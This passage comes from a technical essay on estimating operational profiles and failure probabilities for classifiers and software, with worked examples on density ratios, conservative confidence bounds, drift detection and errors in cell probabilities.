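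A difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means. By Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula, ρ is infinite if the field data spread more than √2 (about 1.41) times as widely as the dataset in even one direction. This could easily happen with a dataset photographed in tidy conditions. The effective sample size calculated from the dataset may still look large, because the dataset is unlikely to include the extreme images that should have enormous weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes that the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

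The density ratio is undefined if the field produces inputs that the dataset could never contain, which is the same gap that the top-k method leaves. It is also undefined if the two sets of data lie on different thin sheets, as photographs from two cameras might. A classifier could then separate field images from dataset images perfectly by their sensor noise, even if both cameras had photographed the same street. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problem of undefined ratios for sequences of events in several sciences.

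The effective sample size doesn't reveal coverage gaps. If 1,000 daylight images all get equal weight, the effective sample size is 1,000, even for a fleet that takes 20% of its images at night. Zhao therefore recommends checking for coverage gaps as well as extreme weights.

Recent work has tried to get around the dimension problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, build the ratio from one-dimensional projections of the data, which works best if the two distributions differ mainly in a few directions. Another approach inserts intermediate distributions between the dataset and the field, estimates the ratio for each small step and multiplies the results. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) warns that the analyst must then evaluate some of these ratios at inputs unlike the data used to fit them.

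These methods are hard to check on photographs because nobody knows the true ratio. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) avoided this problem by merging cats, dogs, cars and trucks into two broader classes and changing the proportion of cats to dogs, so that the correct weights could be calculated from the known proportions. In a real deployment, an analyst would similarly do better to weight by a few conditions that affect failures, such as light and weather, than by every pixel.

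### Expert scaling and simulation

Before deployment there are no field data to compare with. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with records from earlier, similar products, scaling them according to expert knowledge, and adding simulated or generated data. These inputs do not have to be labelled to help estimate the profile.

Suppose an older fleet took 10% of its images at night, and an expert expects the new fleet to take 20% at night. Each night image then gets a weight of 2, and each daylight image gets a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. For the road-sign model, these weights raise the estimated failure probability from 0.0059 to 0.0108. If the expert considers any night share from 15% to 25% plausible, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.0084 to 0.0133, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 0.0108 alone.

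*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies expert knowledge to tests that a company has already run. Such tests often cover combinations of conditions systematically, regardless of how common each combination is. The method sorts the tests into classes and takes the probability of each class from a model of the conditions in which the system will work. It needs test data in every class, and the model must describe the conditions in more detail than the test labels do.

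A simulator can supply images of rare conditions, but whoever sets it up chooses how often each condition appears, such as fog in half the simulated drives. Simulated images can also differ from real ones in ways that change the failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, found no rigorous method for measuring a simulator's realism and translating it into risk. Dong and colleagues therefore require some real-world testing to validate a simulation.

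### Different users of one service

A log of a whole service combines inputs from all its users, so it has the same weakness as a profile averaged over several plants. Zhao argues for assessing each group of users separately, and adds that users can disagree about what counts as a failure. In that case, both the cell probabilities and the cell failure rates differ between users.

Estimating a separate profile for each group leaves little data for each. Suppose disputes are 5% of all conversations with the billing assistant, and one small business has had 20 conversations, 3 of them disputes. Its own share is 15%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Zhao suggests *partial pooling*, which moves the estimate for a small group towards the overall figure. If the overall figure counts as much as 80 conversations, the estimate becomes

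$$\frac{3 + 80 \times 0.05}{20 + 80} = 0.07$$

This estimate has the same form as the Dirichlet estimate for cell counts, with the prior mean taken from the other customers' data. In a full analysis, the weight of 80 would be calculated from how much the groups differ, and it should be smaller if they differ widely. Where the records aren't good enough for a precise figure, Zhao recommends using a range of plausible profiles and testing any profile by whether it helps predict later failures.

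### A bound for a profile that differs from the tests

An assessor can also accept that the profile is uncertain and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) develops such a bound for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. The protection system at the British power station Sizewell B was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001.

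The bound requires the following:

- Every demand belongs to exactly one class.
- The tests are independent, and those in each class represent the demands of that class.
- The assessor can recognise every failure.
- The system has passed all N tests.

Let n_i be the number of tests in class i and λ_i its unknown failure rate. The chance that the system passes all the tests is the product of the terms (1 − λ_i)^(n_i). For a confidence level of 1 − α, Bishop and Povyakalo keep every set of failure rates for which this chance is at least α. Since 1 − λ is never greater than e^(−λ), all of these satisfy

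$$\sum_i n_i\,\lambda_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

They then look for the failure rates that make the weighted sum of p_i × λ_i as large as possible. The worst case puts all the failures in the class that has the fewest tests for its probability, which gives

$$\lambda \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If the tests follow the profile exactly, every p_i/n_i equals 1/N and the bound is ln(1/α)/N. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so 3,000 successful tests support a bound of 0.0010.

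In their example, 3,000 tests cover five classes. Class 3 then turns out to be 10 percentage points more common than expected, and class 5 is less common by the same amount.

| Class | Tests | Expected probability | Actual probability | Actual probability ÷ tests × 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.0509 |
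| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.0008 |

The bound rises from 0.0010 to 0.0509 because only six tests cover a class that now makes up a tenth of demands. An exact calculation gives 0.0401, so the simpler formula somewhat overestimates the bound. Ehrenberger's earlier formula gives less than a sixth of the exact value here.

Extra tests can protect against such surprises. With 300 more tests of class 3, the worst case is a 10-point rise in class 1, which gives a bound of 0.0023. With 300 more tests in every class, 1,500 in all, the original bound of 0.0010 holds whichever class grows by 10 points.

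Very rare classes need less effort. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum of about five tests per class. For 50 rare classes, this adds at most 250 tests, compared with the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001.

The method suits a short list of classes. If the classes were the tiny cells of the reliability model, the bound would be almost 1, for the same reason as when a tester assigns untested cells a failure rate of 1. The condition of no failures is also too strict for most image classifiers. One with an error rate of 1% would fail about 30 of the 3,000 tests. An assessor could still use the bound for dangerous errors alone if none occurred in testing.

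### When the profile changes

A profile that was correct at launch can become wrong later. In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) address profiles that differ from the one used in testing and profiles that change continuously. Their method partitions the input space and applies Bayesian inference in two stages. They demonstrated it on invented examples and real web services.

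Partitions let the analyst reuse the failure rates when only the proportions change, as with the spacecraft's modes of operation. Suppose the daytime fleet's first 1,000 logged images include 10 taken at night and the next 1,000 include 60. Updating only the weights raises the estimate from 0.00149 to 0.0039. If the analyst pools the two logs instead, the older data reduce the share of night images to 3.5% and the estimate to 0.0027, so the estimate responds more slowly to a real change.

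A running estimate solves this by gradually reducing the weight of old data. For example, the analyst can multiply the weight of every earlier image by 0.999 each time a new one arrives. The same method works for a kernel density estimate, where the bumps on old data points shrink over time. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) applies running updates to class frequencies. For sudden changes, Dong and colleagues recommend adding a change-point detector, which signals when recent data no longer fit the earlier distribution.

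Forgetting makes it harder to estimate the probabilities of rare cells. With a forgetting factor of 0.999, the effective sample size never exceeds about 2,000, however long the system runs. A cell with a probability of 0.0001 would have an average effective count of 0.2, so the running estimate would provide almost no information about it.

Changes in rare cells are slow to detect for the same reason. Suppose a cell's probability doubles, and the analyst wants a 95% chance of detecting the change with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The analyst needs enough demands that about 16 would fall in the cell at the old rate, or 32 at the new one.

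| Probability before doubling | Demands needed | Time at 1,000 independent demands a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 | less than 2 days |
| 0.001 | 16,000 | 16 days |
| 0.0001 | 160,000 | 5 months |
| 0.000001 | 16 million | more than 40 years |

These figures are for one cell that the analyst chose in advance. With a million cells and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 50,000 would raise false alarms, so the threshold would have to be much stricter and the delays longer.

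A larger increase shows up sooner, but perhaps not before the system fails. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a class of demands whose probability is estimated at one in a million but could really be about one in 10,000. At 1,000 demands a day, the first demand from that class would arrive after ten days on average, and there is a 5% chance that none would arrive in the first month. If the system always fails on such demands, the first demand to reveal the change also causes a failure.

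If the probability of a single cell doubles from 0.000001, the failure probability rises by at most 0.000001. The increase can be much larger when many rare cells become more common together. If fog covers 10,000 such cells and their probabilities all double, fog goes from 1% of demands to 2%. A detector that monitors each cell separately would take decades to detect this change, while one that counts foggy images would take less than two days. But the analyst has to think of fog beforehand and be able to recognise it in unlabelled images.

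Unlabelled data also may not reveal a change in the failure rates. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes radar detectors whose background echoes change after deployment, when the true labels are generally unavailable. If such a change makes the detector worse within a cell, updating p_i does not correct the old λ_i, and the analyst needs new labelled data from that cell.

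## How errors in cell probabilities change the failure-per-demand figure

Every method of estimating cell probabilities leaves some error, and its effect on the failure-per-demand figure depends on which cells it falls in. An overestimate in one cell and an equal underestimate in another cancel out if the model fails equally often in both. If the model usually fails in only one of them, the same errors can double the figure.

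### Splitting the error into three parts

Write p̂_i and λ̂_i for the estimated probability and failure rate of cell i, and λ̂ for the resulting estimate of the failure probability per demand. The total error is then exactly

$$\hat\lambda-\lambda=\sum_i(\hat p_i-p_i)\,\lambda_i+\sum_i p_i\,(\hat\lambda_i-\lambda_i)+\sum_i(\hat p_i-p_i)(\hat\lambda_i-\lambda_i)$$

The first sum is the error that wrong weights would cause if every failure rate were right. The second is the error that wrong failure rates would cause if every weight were right. The third adds up the product of the weight error and the failure-rate error in each cell.

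Consider a model with three cells. The analyst overestimates the probability of the rare cell and underestimates its failure rate.

| Cell | True probability | True failure rate | Estimated probability | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The true failure probability is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0050 = 0.0068, and the estimate is 0.00988. Errors in the weights contribute +0.00508 to the difference, errors in the failure rates contribute −0.00100, and the product of the two errors contributes −0.00100. The product is as large as the failure-rate term because the estimated weight of the rare cell is twice the true one. Errors of that size are normal for rare cells, so dropping the product because it multiplies two small numbers, as people often do, can omit a sizeable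 part of the error.

### How far a wrong profile can move the result

The *total variation distance* between two profiles is the amount of probability that would have to move between cells to turn one into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left|\hat p_i-p_i\right|$$

If both sets of weights add up to 1, the worst that can happen is that all this probability moves between the cell with the lowest failure rate and the cell with the highest. The first part of the error is therefore at most

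$$\mathrm{TV}\times(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})$$

With only two cells, the error reaches this limit. The two fleets in the road-sign example differ by 0.19 in their share of night images, and the failure rates of the two cells differ by 0.049. The product, 0.0093, equals the difference between the fleets' failure probabilities.

Published scores for language models show the effect of the second factor. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested four models on yes/no questions about short passages and on multiple-choice reading questions for high-school students. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the first set and 55.2% on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then raised the share of multiple-choice questions from 10% to 90%, which moves 0.8 of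 the probability. By the formula, GPT-4o's failure probability rises by 0.8 × 0.357 ≈ 0.29, and Sonnet's by only 0.8 × 0.060 ≈ 0.05. An analyst who knew very little about how often each type of question occurs in use could therefore still estimate Sonnet's failure probability fairly precisely.

GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is suspicious, because its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 82.0% on the same questions. It also conflicts with Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' description of their fitted results, which ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o mini on these questions. The comparison still illustrates the formula, but I wouldn't use it to choose between the models.

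When failures are rare, a limit based on relative errors is more useful. If every estimated weight is within 20% of the true one, the weighted sum is also within 20% of its true value. In the three-cell example, that means an error of at most 0.0014. In the same case, at most 0.02 of the probability can move between cells, so the total variation limit is about 0.01, one and a half times the quantity being estimated.

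Both limits assume the worst arrangement of errors, and they are almost uninformative when cells are very small. Suppose an analyst counts 60,000 images in the eight-dimensional latent grid. The occupied cells get all the estimated probability but hold almost none of the true probability, so the total variation distance is nearly 1. The weighted sum can still be accurate, as a later calculation shows.

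A kernel estimate that places some probability outside the input space violates the assumption that the cell weights add up to 1. If the weights total 0.71 and are all too low by the same factor, the estimated failure probability is 29% too low.

### When the data miss a rare cell

Suppose the analyst in the three-cell example knows all the failure rates exactly but estimates the cell probabilities by counting how many of 100 independent demands fall in each cell. The rare cell has probability 0.01, so the chance that none of the 100 demands falls in it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

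| Demands from the rare cell | Chance | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.0068 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.0118 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.0168 or more |

The average estimate over many such datasets is 0.0068, so the method is unbiased. But an analyst has only one dataset, and more than a third of the time the estimate from it is about a quarter of the true value.

For counts of n independent demands with known failure rates, the variance of the weighted sum is

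$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i p_i\lambda_i^2-\lambda^2\right)$$

With n = 100 this gives a standard error of 0.0050. Reducing it to 10% of the true value takes about 5,300 demands. An ordinary test with labelled demands would take about 14,600, because it must determine both which cell each demand is in and whether the model fails on it.

The analyst also has to calculate the standard error from the same 100 demands. If none of them reached the rare cell, the formula uses only the other two cells and gives a standard error of about 0.0003. The analyst would then report 0.0018 ± 0.0003, which is 19 standard errors below the true value. Bootstrapping would give the same misleading standard error, because it only resamples the original demands and so can't produce one from the rare cell.

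### The independence assumption

Zhao and colleagues calculate the variance of their estimate by assuming that all the estimated cell probabilities and failure rates are independent of each other. Dong and colleagues keep this assumption for problems small enough to go through every cell. With V for variance, their formula is

$$V[\hat\lambda]=\sum_i\left(\hat\lambda_i^2\,V[\hat p_i]+\hat p_i^2\,V[\hat\lambda_i]+V[\hat p_i]\,V[\hat\lambda_i]\right)$$

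For a cell with an estimated probability of 0.010 ± 0.003 and an estimated failure rate of 0.5 ± 0.1, the three variance terms are 0.00000225, 0.00000100 and 0.00000009. The cell's contribution of 0.005 therefore has a standard error of about 0.0018. This calculation is valid for a single cell if its two estimates are independent, but adding up the variances of different cells leaves out every covariance between them.

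Estimates from counts are negatively related. They have to add up to 1, so a demand that lands in one cell is a demand that did not land in another. For n demands, the covariance between two cells is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p_i,\hat p_j)=-\frac{p_i\,p_j}{n}$$

Leaving out these negative terms can only make the variance too large, which is at least a cautious error. For two equally likely cells with known failure rates of 0.010 and 0.012, and 100 demands, the true standard error of the sum is 0.0001, because it hardly matters which cell a demand falls in. The independence formula gives 0.0008, eight times as much.

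Kernel estimates for neighbouring cells rise and fall together. Suppose that a model's failures lie in 1,000 such cells, each with a standard error of e. If their errors move together exactly, the sum has a standard error of 1,000e. The formula for independent errors gives √1,000 × e, or about 32e, which is too small by a factor of about 32. Dividing the same region into 100,000 cells would raise that factor to about 316, even with the same data and model.

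An easy fix is to bootstrap the whole sum. The analyst resamples the data points, recalculates all the cell probabilities and λ̂, and repeats this many times. The spread of the λ̂ values includes the effect of covariances between the estimated cell probabilities, but not smoothing bias or the effect of any rare cells that the data missed.

The assumption also covers the relation between weights and failure rates, and that part is false if the analyst estimates the profile from the classifier's training data. Training makes a classifier unusually accurate near its training points, and a narrow kernel puts extra weight on those same regions. In the running example on the unit square, the error rate was 0.0005 on the training data and 0.0180 on the test data. Counting the training points cell by cell would give all the weight to cells that contain them. A bandwidth as wide as 50 cells smooths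 out most of this effect, and using fresh data avoids it entirely.

### The sum as an average over data points

The kernel-weighted sum can be accurate even if nearly all the individual cell probabilities are badly wrong. To see why, write k_i(x) for the share of a bump centred at x that lies in cell i. The estimated probability of the cell is the average of these shares over the n data points X₁ to X_n:

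$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k_i(X_j)$$

Now suppose that every cell failure rate is known. Putting this estimate into the weighted sum and changing the order of addition gives

$$\sum_i\hat p_i\,\lambda_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(X_j)\qquad\text{where}\qquad s(x)=\sum_i k_i(x)\,\lambda_i$$

The quantity s(x) is a *smoothed failure rate*, the average failure rate of the cells under a bump at x. It is the chance that the model would fail if someone moved the demand x by a random step drawn from the kernel. The weighted sum is then a plain average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. If those numbers have mean μ, the variance of their average is at most

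$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}$$

This limit does not depend on the number of dimensions or cells. Halving the standard error takes four times as much data whether the input space has two dimensions or 784.

What remains is a bias from the smoothing. On average, the sum gives the failure probability for demands that have all taken a random step, instead of for the real demands. If the failure rate varies smoothly, this bias is roughly

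$$\frac{h^2}{2}\int f(x)\,\nabla^2\lambda(x)\,dx$$

More data cannot reduce the smoothing bias unless the analyst also narrows the bandwidth h. The bias can grow with the dimension d, because a random step with standard deviation h in each of d directions has a length of about h√d.

For example, if demands follow a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions and a model fails whenever the first coordinate is above 2, the true failure probability is 0.0228. With 60,000 data points and the rule-of-thumb bandwidth of 0.37, the sum averages 0.0304, a third too high. Reducing the bandwidth to 0.05 brings the average to 0.0229, with a standard error of about 0.0006.

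That second estimate has a typical error of less than 3%. With the same data and bandwidth, the density estimate at the centre of the distribution has a typical error of about 160 times the density itself. An estimate of the sum can therefore be useful even when the estimates of its weights are far off, because the errors in the weights nearly cancel over a region that contains many data points.

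Cross-validation and the rule of thumb both choose a bandwidth that suits estimating the density, but that bandwidth is too wide for estimating the sum. At the best bandwidth for the density, the bias of the sum shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)), while its standard error shrinks as n^(−1/2). In eight dimensions, a thousand times as much data would cut the standard error by a factor of 32 but the bias by a factor of only about 3.

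If the bandwidth is zero, each data point's weight all goes to its own cell. The smoothing bias then disappears, and the sum becomes the failure rate of each data point's cell, averaged over the data points. An analyst would therefore not need kernels to estimate λ if all the failure rates were known and the data represented use.

### Rechecking the bound for the unit square

Zhao and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891 for the running example, with a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.004899. These figures can't all be right. Their bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which would be

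$$0.004891+1.96\times\sqrt{0.000004}\approx 0.0088$$

The published bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, since 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899. The same reading fits the other two artificial datasets, allowing for rounding. The column is probably mislabelled, and the bound is what the method produced.

A standard deviation of 0.000004 is less than a thousandth of the estimate. To judge whether that is plausible, we need to know the size of the dataset, which Zhao and colleagues do not state. A training error of 0.0005 implies at least about 1,800 training points, because one mistake among fewer points would give a higher error rate.

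The estimate is an average over data points, so the spread between points gives a rough standard error. If demands and failures both fall around the middle of the square, in clusters about as wide as one bump, the smoothed failure rate has a standard deviation across data points of about half its mean, or 0.0024. Dividing by the square root of the number of points gives a standard error of 0.000055 for 2,000 points and 0.000024 for 10,000, about 14 and 6 times the published value of 0.000004. Reaching the published value would take about 370,000 points.

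Even the larger standard error raises the upper bound only to about 0.0050. The model's error rate on the test data was 0.0180, more than three times as high. Chance could account for some of the difference, but if the test set had 1,000 points, the standard error of the test error rate would be only 0.0042.

Drift in the profile can't explain the gap here. Siemens set the challenge as a game in which an assessor picks a region of the square and a probability distribution, draws random points from that distribution and labels them by whether they lie in the region. Competitors must bound the chance that the next random point is misclassified. The game is therefore designed so that the data represent use, and this is about as favourable a case as the method will meet.

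The remaining possible explanations for the gap are errors in the weights and errors in the failure rates. For errors in the weights alone to explain it, the true density where the model fails would have to average 6.0, compared with the estimated 1.64. This is possible if the demands are far more concentrated than they appear under the wide kernel.

Errors in the cells' failure rates could explain the gap more simply. If demands were spread evenly, only about 3% of them would fall in cells that contain at least one of 2,000 data points, and 15% in cells that contain at least one of 10,000. The remaining cells are empty, and where the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority vote puts the failure rate near 0 instead of 1. Such cells would account for the whole gap if they held 1.3% of the demands. With an even spread, they would fill a strip just over three cells wide across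 the square, which could plausibly lie along the boundary between two classes.

### Unknown failure rates in empty cells

The calculation with known failure rates shows that finding the smoothed failure rate at a data point requires the failure rate of every cell under the bump. When data are scarce, most of those cells are empty in two dimensions, and practically all of them are in eight or more. Smoothing spreads weight onto the empty cells but provides no information about how the model performs in them.

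Suppose 90% of the estimated weight lies on empty cells. If the analyst underestimates their average failure rate by 0.01, the failure-per-demand estimate is 0.009 too low, however accurate the weights are. A narrower bandwidth moves weight back to cells with labelled data, where the tester can measure the failure rate. At zero bandwidth, the tester has at most n cells to examine. The result then resembles an ordinary test on n labelled demands, except that each demand contributes its cell's failure rate instead of a pass or fail.

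The number of data points, n, still limits the estimate. If a kind of demand makes up one in 100,000 and always causes a failure, a sample of 10,000 data points will include no such demand about 90% of the time, and testing the occupied cells more thoroughly would not reveal the failure.

Dong and colleagues treat errors in the weights and failure rates as negligible next to the error from drawing only k norm balls. In the simplest case, with equal weights and exact failure rates, the n available balls are themselves a random sample of demands. The true variance is then proportional to 1/k + 1/n, while the reported one includes only 1/k. The reported standard error is too small by a factor of

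$$\sqrt{1+\frac{k}{n}}$$

If the tester draws one ball for every hundred available, the true and reported standard errors differ by 0.5%, and the assumption is harmless. If k equals n, as it did for MNIST, the true standard error is 41% larger than the reported one.

Drawing more balls shrinks the reported uncertainty towards zero but leaves the errors in the profile unchanged. In the three-cell example, suppose the 100 demands missed the rare cell and the tester draws a million balls from those available. The result would be 0.0018 with a reported standard error of about 0.000003, while the true value would still be 0.0068. Increasing k also does not remove the error from double counting the profile in the published weights.

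### Sensitivity studies from software engineering

Researchers in software reliability studied profile errors long before anyone applied profiles to classifiers. Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, examined how such errors affect the failure rate in the field. Two other studies from the 1990s reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Both concern *reliability-growth models*. Engineers test a program, repair each fault they find and record when each failure occurs. A growth model fits a curve to these times and predicts how often the repaired program will fail.

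In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego used a software tool to generate random flow graphs, which are diagrams of the possible paths through a program. They introduced errors into the operational profile and compared the estimates of four growth models. They found that the error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, and called for more robust models. In a companion study, *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Garg and colleagues reported the same pattern for two of the models.

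In contrast, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, found that profile errors did not heavily affect the models' predictions. They used a software system whose faults they knew in advance, so they could measure its actual reliability as testing went on and compare it with the predictions under different profiles. They also found that the effect of profile errors depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

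That last finding may reconcile the two. Suppose a cell has probability 0.01 in the field, and a fault causes a failure on every demand from that cell. Testers find and repair the fault as soon as they draw a test from the cell. The table shows the chance that the fault remains after testing if the testers use a wrong probability for the cell.

| Probability used in testing | Fault survives 300 tests | Fault survives 3,000 tests |
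|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 5% | almost never |
| 0.005 | 22% | almost never |
| 0.001 | 74% | 5% |

After 300 tests, halving the cell's probability multiplies the chance of survival by more than four, so the response is far from linear. After 3,000 tests, the same error makes almost no difference. A short test campaign would therefore produce results like those of Chen and colleagues, and a long one results like those of Pasquini and colleagues. The studies also differ in other ways, including that one used random graphs and the other a single software system, so test length is only one possible explanation.

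The reassuring result for well-tested software relies on repairs, so it does not carry over to a fixed classifier, where testing doesn't remove any faults. With the cell failure rates held constant, the weighted sum is linear in the weights, so doubling the error in every weight doubles how much the sum changes.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they push the failure-per-demand figure in the same direction or cancel out. In *Sensitivity of system reliability to usage profile changes*, Weyns and Runeson (2005) use a *Markov model*, which describes a system by the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They calculate the largest effect a single change in use can have and the statistical effect of many independent changes. The total variation limit corresponds to the first kind of calculation. Many small independent errors usually change the figure much less, because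 some raise it and others lower it.

A simulation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues shows how errors that cancel can make a wrong profile look better than the right one. They invented a system with four kinds of task and a true success probability of 0.5860, simulated test results, and estimated the success probability under three profiles. The table gives the errors for their simplest method, which treats each kind of task separately and starts from a flat prior.

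| Profile | Error with 1,900 test tasks | Error with 19,000 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of test tasks | 0.0127 | 0.0047 |
| True profile with 20% noise | 0.0120 | 0.0027 |
| True profile | 0.0078 | 0.0068 |

The true profile gave the best estimate with the smaller test set and the worst with the larger one. Its 90% interval with the larger set runs from 0.5836 to 0.6017 and contains the true value, so an error of 0.0068 is within the range expected by chance. In that case, errors in the estimated success rates raised the result, and the wrong weights, by chance, offset part of the increase. A single simulated dataset for each size can't show which profile is best on average.

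The differences between the rows are small partly because the noise was mild. If no weight is off by more than 20%, at most about a tenth of the probability has moved between cells. The results for the new method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose are harder to use. In two of the three cases with the larger test set, the method's median estimate is below the lower end of its 90% interval, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

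### Checking the weights against new demands

An analyst can check the estimated probabilities of groups of cells, but not of a single tiny cell, because new data will almost never reach it. To check the groups, the analyst sets aside some demands from actual use, estimates the profile without them, adds up the predicted probabilities within each group, and compares each total with the share of the set-aside demands that fall in that group.

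Suppose the analyst sorts the cells of a road-sign model into five groups and has 1,000 independent demands that were not used in the estimate.

| Group | Predicted share | Expected count | Observed count | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 0.70 | 700 | 690 | 0.001 |
| Day, rain | 0.15 | 150 | 148 | 0.003 |
| Night, clear | 0.10 | 100 | 97 | 0.01 |
| Night, rain | 0.04 | 40 | 43 | 0.03 |
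| Fog | 0.01 | 10 | 22 | 0.2 |

Pearson's chi-squared test is a standard check for such tables. The analyst squares the difference between each group's observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Here the total is 14.9, of which fog contributes 14.4. With five groups, a total above 9.5 would occur only 5% of the time if the predicted shares were right, so the profile fails the check.

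The predicted and observed shares differ by a total variation distance of only 0.015, and four of the five groups match well. But the predicted shares give a failure probability of 0.0054, and the observed shares give 0.0078, which is 46% higher. A check of overall agreement alone could easily miss an error with this much effect on the failure probability.

The analyst should group the cells by ranges of estimated failure rate, because moving probability between cells with the same failure rate does not change the result. If the cells in one group have failure rates between 0.1 and 0.3 and together hold 1% of the probability, moving that probability around within the group changes the result by at most 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The analyst has to choose the groups before looking at the new counts.

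A more direct check is to look up the estimated failure rate of the cell each new demand falls in, and average these rates. In the example this gives 0.0078, with a standard error of about 0.0009. Comparing this with the original 0.0054 tests only for errors in the weights that change the final figure.

Neither version detects wrong failure rates. To detect them, the analyst needs correct labels for the new demands to compare the predicted and actual numbers of failures in each group. On the unit square, comparing the totals across all demands was enough to reveal the gap between 0.0049 and 0.0180.

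The new demands should also come from different days or journeys than the data behind the profile. If the 22 foggy images are consecutive frames from one drive, they amount to one observation of fog, and the chi-squared test will greatly exaggerate the evidence. 1,000 demands are also too few to estimate the probability of very rare groups accurately. A group that never appears among them could still make up 0.3% of demands in use, and if the model always fails on it, the failure probability could be 0.003 higher than the estimate.
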